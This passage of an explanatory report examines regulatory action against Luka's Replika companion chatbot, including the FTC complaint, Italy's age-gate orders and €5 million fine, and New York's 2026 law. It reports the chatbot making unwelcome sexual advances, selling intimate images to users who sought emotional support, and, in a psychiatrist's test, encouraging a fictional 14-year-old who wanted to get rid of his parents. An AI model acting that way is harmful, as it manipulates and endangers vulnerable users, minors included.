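The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of those collected. The share of users who were harassed could be lower, because unhappy users are overrepresented among reviewers, or higher, because the researchers discarded long reviews, which may have been the most detailed, and did not read the tens of thousands that GPT-3.5 had not flagged. Finding the true rate would require a random sample of conversations, which only Luka could readily supply, and some way of knowing which advances were unwelcome.

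### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint against Luka with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. They accused the company of deceptive marketing and product design, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025). Chow (2025) reported the filing for TIME in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*.

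Encode pointed out that Luka charged for features including deeper romantic relationships and intimate images that the chatbot sends on demand. Encode's vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, said in a statement published by the group that Replika promised users a "professional girlfriend and therapist" but was built to exploit them.

The groups have a stronger case for deception where Luka attracts people with promises of friendship or emotional support and the chatbot then tries to sell them sexual pictures, since selling sexual content to adults who want it is not deceptive in itself. Several of the Google Play reviews support that accusation because they came from people who had wanted help with their problems and got a sales pitch. But the reviews end in October 2023, more than a year before the complaint, so they cannot show how the app behaved when the groups filed it.

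Luka did not respond to several requests for comment from TIME, according to OAIMA's *AI App Faces FTC Complaint* (2025), which reprints part of Chow's article. The FTC does not have to act on such complaints and usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it is unclear whether this complaint had any effect.

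## Keeping minors out: the age gate and the Italian orders

Luka's terms restrict Replika to adults, so the company needs a way to recognise minors. The simplest is an age gate, a screen that asks for a date of birth and turns away anyone whose answer puts them under the age limit. It relies entirely on users being honest. Age verification checks age against something other than the user's word, such as an identity document, a payment card or an estimate from a photo of the face. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also uses "age verification" for Luka's date-of-birth screen, which makes the screen sound stronger than it is.

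### Two accounts of February 2023

When the Garante issued its block on 2 February 2023, Replika's registration asked for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. The Garante also found that users could tell the chatbot they were minors without losing access. Some of the chatbot's replies were clearly unsuitable for children.

Luka disagreed in its letter of 8 May 2023, saying that an age gate had kept anyone under 18 out of its mobile app even before the order. Both accounts may be partly right. Luka had told the regulator in March that it was now adding an age gate to all registration pages, so perhaps the app already had one and the website did not. The Garante does not specify which it examined, but it concluded that Luka had no age checks, either at registration or afterwards. Luka could have contested this when the regulator brought formal charges in February 2024, but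 it never replied.

Luka's privacy policy at the time also weakens its account. In it, Luka told children under 13 not to submit personal data, which it said US law required, but did not mention that 13- to 17-year-olds were also barred. Luka pointed out that it had given the app a 17+ rating in Apple's App Store, the highest then available, but that was still a year below its own limit of 18.

### The conditions for reopening

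On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended its block, subject to six conditions. Luka replied on 14 July that it had met them all and that the new measures would apply in Italy once the service reopened there.

| What the Garante required | What Luka said it had done |
|---|---|
| Show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they register | Added the updated policy to the registration process |
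| Put an age gate on every registration page | Added a date-of-birth check to every page |
| Stop minors from entering a different date of birth after a refusal | Introduced a 24-hour cooling-off period |
| Give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data, or object to its use | Provided a way to make these requests |
| Submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with language analysis that could block them later | Introduced language analysis that asks self-declared minors to reconfirm their age |
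| Submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate content | Let users flag replies and rate their sessions |

The cooling-off period is a time after a failed age gate during which the user cannot try another date of birth. Without it, a child who was refused could immediately try again with an earlier date. Luka said that its software recognised the account and refused a new date, and that it also placed a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, to block further attempts from the same browser.

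Language analysis might catch minors who had lied at the age gate. In March 2023 Luka said it was working on a system that would flag people who were probably under 18 and lock them out until they had proved their age by stronger means. The version it described in July was much weaker. It would send users who identified themselves as minors back to the age gate, where they would see the same question they had presumably answered falsely before.

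Luka also planned to require card details from anyone in Italy who wanted the paid version, and presented this as additional age verification. This was the only measure that relied on more than what users said about their age, and it did not apply to the free version.

### How a 15-year-old could get through

The Garante checked the system again before its decision of 10 April 2025 and found three gaps.

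1. She enters her real date of birth, and the age gate turns her away. If she gives up here, the safeguard has worked, and some children probably do give up.
2. The cooling-off period should now stop a second attempt. But the Garante found that it did not work in private browsing, where someone who had failed the first check could still register with a new email address, even a fictitious one. Presumably the cookie was missing from the private session and the software did not connect the new address with the old one.
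3. Once inside, she changes the date of birth in her profile to the true one. Luka now has a record that she is 15, but it runs no check and she can keep chatting. This gap is the hardest to excuse, because closing it takes only a comparison of two dates.
4. She tells the chatbot about her homework and her plans for her sixteenth birthday. Nothing happens, because the language analysis responds only to an unambiguous statement that the user is under 18.
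5. She writes "I'm 15". The app finally reacts, by asking her to confirm that she is over 18. The outcome again depends on her own answer.

The system was still better than the one the Garante found in 2023, which did not require users to give an age at all. But Luka had told the Garante that its measures met the conditions, and two of those measures failed fairly simple tests. The tests show that minors could get through, but the decision does not estimate how many did.

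### Why the Garante treated this as a data protection matter

The GDPR doesn't generally require online services to check their users' ages. The Garante instead relied on data minimisation, the principle that a company may process only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Luka's purpose was to provide a companion chatbot to adults. It didn't need minors' data for that, so it should not have collected anything they told the chatbot.

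The Garante combined this with data protection by design, which requires a company to build safeguards into a service from the start. Luka had not assessed in advance the risk that minors would sign up, so it had done nothing to reduce it. The Garante considered the breach serious because children, possibly some under 13, were having highly sensitive conversations with a new technology. It also cited foreign media reports of self-harm associated with the chatbot.

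Enforcing data minimisation through an age gate means making the company ask everyone for a date of birth, but that is a small amount of data compared with months of a child's private conversations. If the gate works, I would not count the extra collection against the Garante's reasoning.

The Garante dropped the charges under the articles on legal grounds for processing and on consent by minors. It reasoned that Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so did not have to identify a legal basis for processing their data. On its own, this reasoning would let a company avoid the rules on children's consent by declaring its service adults-only. The finding on data minimisation largely prevents this, because a company that sets an adults-only rule must also take steps to enforce it. The emergency order of 2023 had also cited the article on sensitive data, such as information about health, but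 the formal charges of 2024 did not.

Luka had sent no defence, but the Garante addressed the possible objection that no common standard for age checks existed and that European authorities were still debating one. It said that a company must meet its duties even if no method works with absolute certainty, especially the duty to check that a user is legally able to enter into a contract. Luka relied on its contract with each user as the legal ground for running the chatbot, so it needed those contracts to be valid.

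That is a convincing answer to a company that had done nothing, but it is less helpful for deciding how strict a check must be. The Garante ordered Luka to close the three gaps but did not tell it to inspect identity documents, so a better-enforced age gate that still relies on the age users state might be enough to comply.

### The fine, the appeal and the new inquiry

The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to the regulator's press release *AI* of 19 May 2025. The published decision omits the amount. The fine also covers Luka's privacy policy, which did not explain the legal basis for each use of data, so the amount does not show how seriously the regulator took the missing age checks alone.

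Luka had 30 days from notification to correct its age checks and privacy policy, and 60 days to report what it had done. The Garante has not published Luka's report or said whether the company met the deadlines.

Luka appealed. Notes on both the decision and the press release describe the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. In a similar case, the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 18 March 2026, and the regulator temporarily removed its decision imposing the fine from its website, according to a notice on the page for Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). PPC Land (2026) reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point, with implications for cross-border enforcement. If the point was about which country's regulator may act, Luka could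 try to use it, but it would need better evidence of its supposed Dutch establishment than it gave the Garante.

The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka developed and trained the language model behind Replika. It asked what risks the company had assessed, what kinds of personal data it had used, how it had protected that data, and whether it had removed or disguised people's identities. If children were using the app, some of the anonymised conversation snippets that Luka said it used to refine its model may have come from them. The Garante does not seem to have announced a result.

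### Replika's current rules and the risk to teenagers

Luka seems to have changed at least one of the three things the Garante criticised. According to Replika's help page on birthdays, online in April 2026, users who entered a wrong date of birth can correct it within 24 to 48 hours. After that, they must confirm their age before chatting again. In April 2025, users could change the date without any check.

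How much this helps depends on what "confirm" means, which the help page does not explain. If users must show a document or pass a facial age estimate, Luka now has real age verification for people who change their date of birth late. If they only have to tick a box or enter another date, little has changed. The page also does not explain what happens to someone who, during the first day or two, enters a date of birth that puts them under the age limit.

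In April 2025 Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, published a risk assessment of companion chatbots, including Replika, Character.AI and Nomi. It concluded that they pose unacceptable risks to anyone under 18, and its researchers warned that teenagers could get past the age limits by entering a false date of birth. The warning agrees with the Garante's tests from the same spring, though both predate the current help page.

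Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, examined what teenagers might encounter once they were using a chatbot. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), he presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional teenagers, each of whom asked them to support two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), and none opposed all six it received.

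TIME reported in June 2025 that when Clark tested Replika, it encouraged a fictional 14-year-old boy who wanted to get rid of his parents. Adults have encountered the same mirroring, but a 14-year-old may be less able to recognise it. The 32% is an average for ten chatbots and does not show how often Replika fails. Klochko told TIME that Replika was only for adults and that anyone posing as a minor was breaking its terms. A real 14-year-old would also be breaking those terms, but Luka's age gate might not stop him.

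### New York's law and Apple's new rating

From 1 January 2027, a date-of-birth screen will probably no longer be enough in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 that bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" features in chatbots for minors. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers sexually explicit content, encouragement of self-harm, flattery, claims to feel human emotions, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. It also prohibits chatbots from using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier.

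Luka could hardly remove all these features for teenagers and still offer them a companion chatbot. New York Governor Hochul said the law would end minors' access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Luka therefore has to find out which of its New York users are adults.

The law makes it difficult to rely on an age gate. Until the state attorney general's detailed rules take effect, an operator may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. The operator must check anyone who claims to be an adult in another way that reasonably guards against circumvention. Operators must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

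The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each minor as a separate violation, a few hundred minors could cost Luka more than the Italian fine. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

The broad wording may cause trouble in court. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, told the Associated Press it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". This ambiguity matters less for Replika than for a general-purpose chatbot, because the app exists to simulate friendship.

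Apple is also tightening its rules, though much less. Since 16 November 2026 it has asked developers whether their apps include a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Apps that do are rated at least 18+. All developers must answer by 12 January 2027 (Yildirim 2026, *Apple to Place Stricter Age Restrictions on Dating Apps*). Replika's romantic partner setting appears to fit the description. Luka chose 17+ before Apple introduced the 18+ rating in the summer of 2025 (Rechsteiner 2026, *App Store*).

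Parents can use an app's 18+ rating to restrict downloads through Apple's Screen Time and its system for approving purchases. This will help families who have switched those controls on, but the rating does not automatically stop a minor from downloading the app, and it does not restrict access to Replika's website.

### The cost to adults' privacy

Stronger age checks would burden adults, who would have to prove their age to use a service that is legal for them. This is a particular concern with Replika because people tell it about their sexual desires, their loneliness and their thoughts of suicide, and many would not want a company to hold those conversations alongside a copy of their passport. A leak would be far worse if it included both. Luka's record adds to the concern, because in April 2025 its privacy policy still did not specify how long it kept personal data.

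Language analysis avoids identity documents but creates its own privacy problem, since software has to search conversations for signs of age. It would also mistake some adults for minors, such as teachers or parents who talk about school, and they would then have to prove their age anyway.

New York's law addresses part of the problem by requiring operators to use information collected for an age check only for that purpose and to delete it immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. Letting users stay anonymous to the operator would protect them more, because data that Luka never receives cannot leak from Luka. An outside service could check a document or a face and tell the company only whether the user is over 18. Users would still have to trust that service, but it would not have their conversations. The privacy objection is therefore a good reason not to send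 identity documents to Luka, but it does little to justify continued reliance on a date of birth that anyone can make up.
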